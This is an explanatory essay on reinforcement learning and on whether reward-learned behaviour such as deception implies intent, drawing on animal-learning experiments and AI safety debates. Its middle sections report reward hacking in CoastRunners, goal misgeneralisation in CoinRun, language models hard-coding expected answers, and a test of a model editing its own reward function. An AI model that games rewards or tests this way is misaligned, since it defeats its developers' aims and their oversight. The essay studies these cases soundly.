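# What reward-maximising agents learn about their environment, and whether learned behaviour implies intent

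## How a reinforcement learner acquires a strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training procedure then adjusts the program so that actions followed by higher scores become more likely. Researchers have used the method to build superhuman chess and Go programs, control robots, study how pricing software behaves in a market, and refine language models.

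Some of these learners arrive at strategies that would count as bluffing, deceiving or colluding in a person. People dispute whether those words apply to a program. A footballer usually feints because of what they expect the defender to think, whereas a program may learn the same movements only because they were rewarded. The difference has legal consequences. Ashton and Franklin (2025) point out in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that the law defines deception partly by the deceiver's intent, and that competition law often prohibits conduct intended to drive other companies out of business. Nobody can enforce such rules against an algorithm without being able to find intent in it.

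### States, rewards and action values

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes a *state*, meaning the information it has about its situation, and takes an *action*. The environment then produces a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a trip through a maze. "Agent" is a technical term that doesn't imply a mind, and it applies even to a program with two possible actions and a list of four numbers.

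A chess move may earn nothing until the game ends forty moves later, so training aims to maximise the total of future rewards, not just the next one. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of 0.99 makes a final reward of 1 worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With a factor of 0, only the immediate reward matters. The factor can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so a factor of 0.9 means a one-in-ten risk of stopping at every step.

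The *action value*, or Q-value, is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows an action in a given state. Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest algorithms in the field, keeps one such number for every pair of state and action and corrects it after every step:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward + discount × best next Q − old Q)

"Best next Q" is the highest value stored for the state the agent has just reached. Discounting it and adding the reward gives a new estimate of the action's value. The bracketed term is therefore the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error to correct at once. The update uses only the state, the action, the reward and the next state, not the reason the action led to that next state.

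The agent mostly picks the action with the highest value, but it also needs to try others now and then to learn their values. A common rule is to pick at random on a small fraction of steps, say one in ten.

### The feint

An agent stands in the middle of a room with one door to the left and one to the right. A guard moves to block whichever door the agent first steps towards. If the agent dashes straight for a door, it beats the guard half the time. If it takes a single step left, the guard commits to the left door and the agent can leave by the right door without fail. Escape earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the episode ends when the agent gets out or runs into the guard. (A step right followed by the left door works just as well; ignoring it keeps the numbers few.)

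The state can be just the agent's position, either in the middle or one step to the left. The agent then has four values to learn. In the middle, there is one for the dash and one for the step left. One step to the left, there is one for going to the right door and one for continuing to the left door. All four values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The dash is the easy case. Each success moves its value halfway to 1 and each failure moves it halfway to 0, so the estimate jumps about with an average of 0.5, which is what a dash is really worth. (Programmers usually shrink the learning rate over time, which lets such an estimate settle.)

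The feint takes two moves, a step left and then an exit by the right door, and the agent learns the value of the second move first. In the first successful episode, the step left earns nothing and leads to a position whose best value is still 0, so its own value stays at 0. The exit then earns 1, and its value rises from 0 to 0.5. In the second episode, the step left again earns nothing but leads to a position now worth 0.5, so its value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. The third episode repeats the process with the exit's value at 0.75.

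| | Value of the step left | Value of the right door afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 successful feint | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.9 | 1 |

After three successes, the step left has an estimated value of 0.45, still slightly below the dash's 0.5. A fourth success raises the step's value to about 0.62, and from then on an agent that picks the highest-valued action will feint.

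Without random exploration, the agent might never learn the feint. If it always took the highest-valued action and its first dash happened to succeed, the value of the dash would be 0.5. Each later failure would halve that value but never bring it down to 0, the value of the untried step left, so the agent would keep dashing for ever. With a random choice on one step in ten, the agent at first performs the whole feint by chance about once in forty episodes, which is often enough for it to learn the strategy.

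The other is the discount factor. Stepping left is worth the discount factor times 1, because the reward arrives one move later. That is more than dashing is worth when the discount factor is 0.9, but not when it is 0.4, so the same algorithm in the same environment would then learn to dash. By choosing this setting, a programmer who has never thought about deception determines whether the agent learns to do something that looks deceptive.

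### Learning without values, and learning with a model

Q-learning stores values and derives the policy from them. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, that gives each action a probability. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent plays out an episode, adds up the discounted reward that followed each action, and subtracts a baseline, usually the average reward expected from that state. The training procedure then shifts the parameters to make the action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative, with larger shifts for larger differences. In the guarded room, an agent that mostly dashes has a baseline of about 0.5. A dash then scores +0.5 or −0.5, and these updates cancel out on average. A completed feint always scores 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for its first step,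 so that step becomes more likely. Many practical systems combine the two approaches, using a policy (the actor) to choose actions and a learned value function (the critic) to supply the baseline. Most of the methods that developers use to train language models by reward are policy-gradient methods.

Both approaches are *model-free*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) first divides reinforcement learning algorithms into model-free and *model-based* methods, before separating methods that learn values from those that optimise a policy directly. A model-based method plans using a model that predicts what each action will cause, which the programmer may supply or the agent may learn from data. Ashton and Franklin write that once training stops, a model-free agent chooses an action by looking it up and cannot predict what that action will change.

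In the guarded room, a model-based learner learns the feint faster than the Q-learner. After one successful feint, it has recorded that a step left leads to the left-hand position and that the right door from there leads out. It can combine these two facts to calculate immediately that the step left is worth 0.9. The Q-learner needed four successes before it preferred the feint.

The same goes for unlearning. Suppose a new guard sees through the trick, so that the right door is always blocked after the step left, while dashing still works half the time. A planner changes course as soon as its prediction about the right door changes. The Q-learner takes longer because failures lower its value for the right door before they lower its value for the step left, just as successes raised them in that order. Its value for the step left stays at 0.9 after the first failure, falls to 0.675 after the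 second and reaches 0.45 after the third, when dashing looks better. A *frozen policy*, a learned policy running with learning switched off, would go on feinting at the new guard indefinitely.

A model in this sense need not represent anyone's mind. For example, a planner can use the prediction "after a step left, the right door opens", which does not mention the guard.

### The guard as part of the environment

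The finished table holds four numbers: 0.5 for the dash, 0.9 for the step left, and then 1 for the right door and 0 for the left door after that step. The resulting behaviour looks like a clear case of deception to anyone watching. The agent gives a false sign of where it is going, the guard acts on the sign, and the agent benefits from the guard's mistake. Yet no entry records what the guard believes or, with the state defined as it is here, even where the guard is standing.

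This is the normal case when several agents share an environment, and no quirk of a toy example. *Reinforcement Learning* describes *independent learning*, the most direct way to apply single-agent algorithms to such settings: each agent treats all the others as part of the environment and runs an ordinary algorithm. Mathematically, the other party disappears into the function that produces the next state:

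P(next state | state, action) = sum over the guard's possible moves of P(guard's move | what the guard sees) × P(next state | state, action, guard's move)

Murphy gives a formula of this kind for self-play, where the opponent runs a mirrored copy of the agent's own policy, but the sum works for any opponent with a fixed policy. The guard appears only on the right-hand side, and the learner samples only from the left-hand side. It observes that a step left leads to a good state, but it can't tell from its data whether that happened because the guard drew a false conclusion or for some other reason.

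Suppose a machine replaces the guard, so there is nobody to deceive. A sensor in the floor drops a shutter over the door on the side where the agent steps, and an agent that dashes beats the shutter half the time. All the probabilities stay the same, so training leads to the same four values. An inspector could not tell from the table which room the agent had trained in.

It is unclear how far this carries over to larger systems. A table is easy to inspect because each number has a known meaning. Most modern learners use neural networks, and those that must remember earlier observations carry an internal state that summarises the past. Such a network has no labelled entry for a guard's belief, but it might still form an internal state that tracks one, particularly if the training environment rewards distinguishing a guard who is looking from one who has turned away. The feint shows that a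 learner can do without such a state, but not whether a particular network has one.

Some systems are designed to model other agents. A programmer can train a second network to predict what the other agents will do and feed its output to the policy. Murphy gives the more ambitious example of Cicero, a program that reached human-level play in the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero learned from records of past dialogues and games to model its opponents' intents and plans explicitly. Treating other agents as part of the environment is therefore a choice, though an attractive one for engineers because it requires no extra components.

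If the guard is learning too, the agent's environment keeps changing: a feint earns reward until the guard adapts, and then a different move does. Even in very small games, two agents that each follow the gradient of their own reward do not always settle on fixed policies. In two-player games with two actions each, if they do settle in the limit of very small learning steps, the result is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own. Independent learners can therefore reach a stable arrangement without either of them storing a description of the other.

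### Three questions

Arguments about such learners tend to run together three things that the feint keeps apart.

Retraining the agent under different conditions shows fairly clearly that the feint depends on the guard's readiness to commit early, the discount factor and exploration. An agent trained against a guard who waits does not learn to feint. The guard's readiness to commit early is thus a cause of the agent's strategy, but it works through the rewards of past episodes, and the trained agent responds only to its own position when it acts.

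From here on, a *representation* means an internal state that carries information about something and that the agent uses because it carries that information. A state can depend on something without representing it. The value of 1 for the right door reflects the guard's habits, but it would be the same if a shutter had produced it. The most demanding question about what an agent represents is whether it has a *theory of mind*, which Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), in *ToM4AI 2025*, describe as the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, intentions and desires. An agent could represent where the guard is, or where the guard will go next, without representing what the guard thinks.

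To intend an outcome is, roughly, to act in order to bring it about. The agent learned to step left because doing so led to escape, which its training rewarded. People disagree about whether this is enough to say that it steps left in order to escape, and the field's vocabulary does not settle the question. Many researchers accept the "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes amount to maximising expected cumulative reward, which would give every reinforcement learner a goal by definition. But, as Murphy remarks, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

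There are four main views on whether learned behaviour implies intent. Some hold that learned behaviour is evidence only of a history of reward, so calling the feint intended adds no information. Others hold that an agent intends an outcome only if it represents that outcome and acts because of the representation, a test that the four-number table appears to fail. A third group, including Ashton and Franklin, thinks that a pattern of behaviour, or the training that produced it, can be enough for intent, even in an agent that only looks up its actions. A fourth group would disregard the agent's state of mind and judge the system, and the people who built or deployed it, by the effects.

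## The case that learned behaviour shows only a history of reward

On the first view, the agent in the guarded room steps left only because stepping left was rewarded in earlier episodes. Anyone who knows the update rule, the settings and the guard's habits can calculate every number in the agent's table and every move it will make. Saying that it steps left in order to escape improves none of these predictions and may lead to a false one. An agent that wanted to get out would presumably stop feinting once a new guard saw through the feint, but the frozen policy keeps feinting.

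People who hold this view argue that well-adapted behaviour is not evidence of an aim, because reward would have produced the same behaviour in an agent without one. They can still accept that some creatures act with aims.

### The law of effect

Psychologists argued about this long before reinforcement learning programs existed. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who studied how cats learn to escape from closed boxes, proposed the *law of effect* in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). According to this law, if satisfaction closely follows a response, the connection between the situation and that response grows stronger, so the response is more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. To illustrate the effect of delay, he wrote that if turning a button opened four boxes after 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds, a cat would form the habit fastest in the first box and would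 almost certainly never form it in the last.

Thorndike's theory explains learning without assuming that animals plan. He rejected the common belief that the idea of a result tends by itself to produce the act, and the belief that being in difficulty tends to make an animal do whatever would end the difficulty. He claimed that the law of effect and a law of exercise, by which repetition strengthens a connection, account for all learning, in people as well as cats. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains the theory, the animals came to "feel like" making a certain response in a certain situation, without coming to expect anything.

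REINFORCE is close to a literal version of this law, with returns above the baseline counting as satisfaction and returns below it as discomfort. Q-learning fits a little less closely, because an action value is a kind of expectation. But it is an expectation only of an amount of reward, and the 0.9 stored for the step left does not record that the reward comes from getting out of a room. A policy-gradient agent can act without even this expectation, because a programmer can discard the baseline after training and run the policy alone.

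A richer account could fit the same behaviour, and comparative psychologists have traditionally chosen between the two by a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan stated in 1894. Morgan, whose dog learned to open a gate after accidentally lifting the latch with its head, held that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, notes that Morgan softened the rule in 1903, so that the lower explanation had to be a fair one. Most readers take the canon to mean that the simplest explanation should be preferred. Thomas found that 18 of 32 history textbooks present it this way, although Morgan wrote on the next page that simplicity is "no necessary criterion of truth".

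Simplicity is also hard to measure. Halina (2026), in *Morgan's Canon*, points out that the explanation with the fewest mental processes may require more evolutionary changes. For instance, if humans have some form of causal learning, an explanation in which chimpanzees have it too may require fewer changes than one in which they don't. She thinks the canon is easier to defend in a narrower form. Under this version, researchers who already know that a species is capable of a basic process, such as associative learning, should rule it out as the explanation for a behaviour before they infer a more complex one.

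Reinforcement learners meet this condition better than any animal does, because programmers wrote their basic process. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever says that the agent has an aim. But a simple update rule can produce a complicated policy, so this does not prove that the agent has no aim.

### Skinner's pigeons

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that reward could shape behaviour even when the behaviour did nothing to earn it. For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he kept eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage where food appeared every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and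 bodies from side to side.

Skinner attributed the habits to accidental reward. Whatever the bird happened to be doing when the food arrived became a little more likely, and so more likely to coincide with the next delivery. Even after Skinner switched off the clock that controlled the food, one pigeon repeated its sideways hop more than 10,000 times before it more or less stopped.

The experiment shows that hopping did not produce the food, but it leaves open whether that pigeon was hopping to get it. Someone watching would probably say that it was. Because the food would have come anyway, the experiment seems to show how easily people see a purpose where there is only a history of reward. But an action can have a purpose even if it doesn't work. Skinner compared his birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and those players do intend to change their luck, though they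 are wrong about what causes it.

A later experiment also cast doubt on Skinner's own explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated his procedure and recorded what the birds did second by second between feedings. Four pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Early in the interval they turned, flapped their wings or moved along the wall. Later, each bird settled into a *terminal response* that lasted until the food came. In all four birds this was eventually pecking, usually at the wall around the food opening.

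If Skinner was right, food should have strengthened whatever the birds most often did just before it came. For three of the four birds, this was at first holding the head in the food opening. After some sessions, pecking abruptly replaced this behaviour. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session, so food could not have strengthened its pecking before the switch.

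Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that in most cases the birds pecked because food makes pigeons peck, and a reliable sign of food, here the time since the last delivery, comes to have the same effect. They rejected accidental reward as an explanation, comparing it to the reasoning of a breeder who starts with white mice, breeds them for 20 generations without selecting for colour, and then credits "accidental selection" for the white mice that result. Pigeons already tended to peck, just as the mice were already white. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) presented this account as a rival hypothesis to Skinner's.

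Neither explanation requires the pigeon to have an aim, so one can still hold the deflationary view, but not the idea that reward alone explains behaviour. For Staddon and Simmelhag, reward works like natural selection. It eliminates behaviours that do worse, but something else has to supply the behaviours it selects from. They expected the learner's own nature to matter most when few rewards depended on what it did, and reward to matter most after long training in which many did. A game-playing program that starts from random moves and plays millions of games is close to the second case. A language model is harder to place because it learns from a vast amount of human writing before anyone rewards it.

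### What reward does to a network

The best-known modern version of the argument is in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. He argues against a common assumption in his field, that a sufficiently capable agent trained by reward will want reward. Turner defines a *reward optimiser* by its choices, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly.

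His argument begins with what reward does in training. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press adjusts the robot's network, making the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations, but does not give it a desire for presses.

The adjustments strengthen computations the network was already performing. While the robot puts rubbish away, its network is presumably processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training reinforces those computations. The most direct way for the robot to become a reward optimiser would be for training to reinforce thoughts about reward, but those thoughts would already have to be guiding some of its actions. Turner saw no more reason to expect thoughts about reward to guide the robot early in training than to expect thoughts about the colour of the walls to do so.

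Turner argued that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success but people don't single-mindedly pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If the only rewarded object in a maze is also the only red one, training favours agents that seek red things just as much as agents that seek reward.

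Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner thought them irrelevant to realistic agents because they assume that the learner tries everything. An agent in the real world can't do that, and one that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

Turner later added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient training. Within that setting, it supports only half of the deflationary view. Turner denied that reward automatically becomes the agent's aim, but he thought trained agents could well have other aims. One of his arguments depends on agents having such aims. A robot that cared about tidying up would foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it care about button-pressing, so it would leave the button alone.

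### The boat and the coin

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) shows that an agent can earn a high reward without doing what its designers intended. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without completing the course.

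The reward explains the circling well. According to DeepMind (2020), rewarding the agent for hitting targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles. Anyone who inferred from the game's name that the agent was trying to win a race would have been wrong. But we would expect the circling whether the agent wanted points, wanted to hit targets, or wanted nothing and just steered left or right in response to each screen. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to change the game after training, for example by removing the points but leaving the targets.

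In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) made a similar change in another game, CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and everything else earned 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dealt competently with the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

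The reward was correct throughout, unlike in the boat race. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in training, so the agent could learn either one. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that spreading coins over only the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

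Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that the agent might have been heading for a tall wall rather than simply going right, so they tested it with an end wall that it could pass through. It went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 trials. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. If we infer one aim from the policy and another from the critic, the same training run produced two different aims, neither of which was to get the coin.

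It may have produced less than that. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline program that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the agent having learned to avoid monsters and lava, rather than from seeking coins. In one level the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

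### Policies that do pursue reward

Turner's critics accept that reward need not become an agent's aim, but they think his argument makes that outcome look less likely than it is. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour agents that aim for reward over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this matters most if the reward constantly differs slightly from the task. When human raters supply the reward, for example, an agent can almost always get slightly more of it by working out what the raters will like.

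This somewhat weakens the argument about red objects, which assumes that reward and its correlates always occur together. In most real training they don't, and each small difference lets training select between a policy that pursues reward and one that pursues a correlate. How much it favours the reward-focused policy depends on whether the network ever produces that policy, and the critics can't settle that by argument.

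The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection, that a model-free training method can produce a policy that is itself a learner, and that this learner can pursue reward. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull it. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely. A second network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained on many games in which the levers sometimes swap. With its weights frozen, this network will pull the wrong lever a few times after a swap, get no reward, and switch to the other. In Branwen's view, training has built a small model of the game into the network, which then uses the model to get as much reward as possible.

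Commenters on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, an online post about networks of this kind, disagreed about how remarkable this is. One wrote that in other cases people would just call it "adaptation", since the network is only responding to what it has observed. Branwen himself pointed out that after training, a one-line rule, roughly "switch if the recent rewards are too low", could replace the network. That rule involves no planning, so the switching alone is weak evidence of planning. The switching does show that a frozen policy can respond to reward as it acts, which the four-number table cannot do. Researchers have found planning inside a model-free agent by examining its network directly.

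Turner reviewed his essay in December 2025. He still held that reward is not by definition what an agent pursues, and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. He also thought the evidence so far supported his prediction that trained systems would not mainly pursue reward for its own sake. Language models had often cheated on their tasks, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem, but Turner counted this as finding an unintended solution, not pursuing the reward signal. When Anthropic tried to lead one of its Claude models by stages to edit the model's own reward function, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

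Turner did withdraw one of his 2022 arguments. He had assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about reward to reinforce. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thought reward-seeking more likely than before, but he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously. Researchers have since begun to measure reward-seeking in language models directly.

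This concession matters for the deflationary view as well as for Turner's. Staddon and Simmelhag made the same point about pigeons, that what reward produces depends on what the learner is already like.

### Aims that selection produces

The comparison with evolution is a problem for anyone who goes further than Turner and denies that trained agents have aims at all. Evolution has no aims and selects only by survival and reproduction, yet it produced people, who make plans. Selection explains both a polar bear's white coat and its stalking of seals. The bear did not grow the coat on purpose, but it may still stalk seals on purpose. How a trait came about is a separate question from how it works now, so explaining a behaviour completely by its history of reward is compatible with the agent having an aim now. The philosopher Fred Dretske even argued that acting for a reason requires a history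 of learning.

The best deflationary argument is that we should not add an aim to an explanation of behaviour that is already complete without one. This seems right for the guarded-room agent, because the explanation uses all four of its numbers and none is left to serve as an aim.

Neural networks are different, because knowing how a network was rewarded is not enough to know what it learned. The coin agent's rewards would have been the same whether it had learned to seek the coin, the wall or the right-hand side. The researchers had to guess which it was seeking and test the guess in new levels. From the guess that it was going right, they could predict what it would do at a wall it could pass through, which they could not predict from its rewards alone. A deflationist can fairly reply that the agent has only a tendency to go right, since its behaviour gives little reason to attribute anything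 more to it.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to put the difference between a tendency and a goal into numbers. They asked how probable an observed path would be if it came from some agent pursuing a reward:

P(path | agent) = sum over possible rewards of P(path | an agent pursuing that reward) × P(that reward)

They then made the same calculation for "devices", which are fixed policies that pursue no goal, and compared the two results. In a small grid world, one policy reliably walked to where the goal had been during training. It had the wrong goal, but the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. The probability was only about 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started anywhere else.

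The result depends on how likely one thinks each reward and each device is before observing the behaviour. A sceptic who gives enough weight to the device "walk to the old goal from anywhere" will get the opposite answer for the first policy. Langosco and colleagues admit that these starting probabilities are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments. Even where it works, the test shows that a goal summarises the behaviour well, and people can still disagree about whether this means the agent has a goal.

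Thorndike himself accepted that a learned act could have a mental cause. He described a man who takes off his hat in church when he sees others do so. By habit, the sight of bare heads makes the man think of having his own hat off, and by a second habit that thought leads him to remove it. Thorndike considered such cases very common. The law of effect explains how the thought came to prompt the act, but the thought is still part of the cause when the man takes off his hat.

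## The case that intent requires a representation of the outcome

On the second view of intent, an agent intends an outcome only if it represents the outcome, values it, and acts because of both. The representation must be something like the thought of Thorndike's churchgoer, who takes off his hat because he first thinks of having it off. The agent in the guarded room therefore intends to get out only if a representation of getting out helps to produce its step left. People who hold this view think experiments can show whether it does.

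### Beliefs, descriptions and plans

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known version of the view in 1963. He argued that a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it together cause the action. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will provide it.

Davidson later added that the desire and belief must cause the action in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. The movement is the one that would satisfy his desire, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of saying in general what the right way is.

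Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that an act is intentional only under some descriptions. A man working a pump handle may be filling a house's water tank and poisoning the people inside with the same movements. If he doesn't know about the poison, he intentionally fills the tank but doesn't intentionally poison anyone. Stepping left in the guarded room likewise both makes the guard move and gives the guard a false belief. An agent might step left to move the guard without intending to deceive anyone.

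The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are parts of plans and play a role that desires and beliefs can't. Someone who intends to fly to Lisbon in June stops comparing destinations, starts looking for flights and turns down invitations for that week. Bratman used this account to distinguish means from side effects. One bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Another intends to kill the children to break the enemy's morale. If a planned troop movement would cause the school to evacuate, the second bomber has a reason to cancel the movement, but the first can attack the factory whether or not the school is evacuated.

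All three philosophers were writing mainly about people, who can usually say why they did something. For a rat or a program, researchers have to look for evidence of intent in its behaviour.

### Spoiling the food

The same movement can be goal-directed on one occasion and a habit on another. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of a person who turns on a light to read, but also does so automatically whenever they enter a dark room. The difference shows only when something changes, such as the bulb failing.

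The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this into a test in 1990. They would explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if it met two conditions. The action must depend on what the animal has learned about whether the action causes the outcome, which is evidence of a belief, and on the outcome's current value to the animal, which is evidence of a desire. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson defended the test by arguing that people find it natural to explain almost anything by beliefs and desires, even the turning of sunflowers, so such explanations mean little unless some behaviour could count against them.

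Dickinson had already helped to show that rats can meet the second condition. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught one group to dislike the food from the lever and a control group to dislike the free food. Researchers usually do this by injecting a rat with lithium chloride, which makes it sick, after it has eaten the food. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

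The rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less than those that disliked the free food. They must have learned during training which food the lever produced, and combined this with their new dislike of it. A later test found the two groups' aversions about equally strong, so feeling ill or being put off food in general does not explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned from pressing that it now led to food they disliked, because no press had produced that food since the aversion formed. Thorndike's law of effect cannot explain the result, because under that law, reward strengthens a response without leaving any record of what the reward was.

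These rats had little practice. According to Nelson, they earned 50 rewards at one press each and another 50 at an average of nine presses each. In experiments published in 1982, Christopher Adams varied the amount of training. One group earned 100 rewards and another 500, at one press per reward, before he made half of each group dislike the food. When he tested them without food, the rats with 100 rewards pressed significantly less if they disliked it, while the rats with 500 pressed about as much whether they disliked it or not. The aversion had worked on the 500-reward rats too, since they pressed less once the lever started delivering the food again. Their pressing had become a *habit*, meaning that it continued after its outcome had lost its value.

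In another of Adams's experiments, one group received as much food as the heavily trained rats but earned only 100 of its rewards, getting the rest free with the levers withdrawn. These rats also ignored the food's loss of value. Nelson concludes that exposure to the food was partly responsible for the change, so repetition alone does not explain it.

Later researchers found that long practice need not produce a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes experiments in which rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing, and only about half of the tones brought any. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, the rats still pressed the lever less when they disliked the pellets. When every tone brought a pellet, a habit did form. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once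 the reward becomes predictable.

Having a choice also seems to affect whether behaviour is goal-directed. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, trained 42 children aged three and four to touch pictures of butterflies, each of which started clips from a different cartoon. They then showed the children one of the cartoons repeatedly until it became less appealing. Children who had been able to choose between the butterflies on every trial now preferred the one that led to the other cartoon. Children who had seen one butterfly at a time showed no preference, even though they had been trained with only about 20 clips.

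Researchers have tested for the belief in a similar way, by reversing the link between the action and the outcome. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which rats earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. Sugar solution then began to arrive at random times, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats with less training pressed that lever less, while rats with more training kept pressing both as before.

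Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that failed a test of this kind for a different reason. A light had regularly signalled food, and the pigeon pecked at the light. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, so the food returned. The light became a signal for food again, and the bird resumed pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. The pigeon started again because not pecking had brought the food back, though an observer would probably say that it was pecking to get food.

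Heyes and Dickinson admitted that a failed test can mislead. Rats trained while hungry to work for sugar solution adjust to being thirsty only if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty, because otherwise they do not know what it is worth to them in that state. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found something similar when 16 rats had to pull a chain and press a lever, in order, to get sugar solution. A single bout of sickness after drinking it reduced the second action but not the first. In another experiment, letting the rats taste the solution again before the test reduced the first action too. Balleine and colleagues think that the second action, which is closer to the food, responds to a simpler process in which signals of the food become less attractive, and that only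 the first depends on what the rat has learned the food is worth.

### Spoiling the exit

The feint also consists of two actions in a required order. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) simulates the rat experiment with a similar two-step task. The agent earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then going to the food tray, until the food is poisoned and the reward becomes −1.

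Suppose escaping the guarded room no longer earns a reward. To copy the rat experiment, an experimenter puts the trained agent outside the room, gives it a reward of 0, and then returns it to the middle of the room. A Q-learner's table has entries only for moves inside the room, so the table is unchanged and the agent still feints. As when the guard saw through the trick, it will stop only after several unrewarded attempts, or never if its policy is frozen. Extra training caused this persistence in Adams's rats, but the Q-learner would show it as soon as it had learned the feint.

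A planner stores the value of being out separately from how to get out. When the experimenter's lesson changes that value from 1 to 0, the calculated value of the feint falls to 0 before the planner has moved. If moving carries a small penalty and standing still is allowed, the planner stands still.

If being outside is now worth −1 and the agent has to move, the planner still steps left, but this time in order to get caught. A dash gets out half the time, so it is worth −0.5, and the full feint is worth −0.9. A step left followed by a walk into the guard at the left door is worth 0. Someone who watched only the planner's first step would conclude that it was as insensitive to the change as the table. Anscombe's point that the same movement can serve opposite purposes is therefore a practical problem for experimenters.

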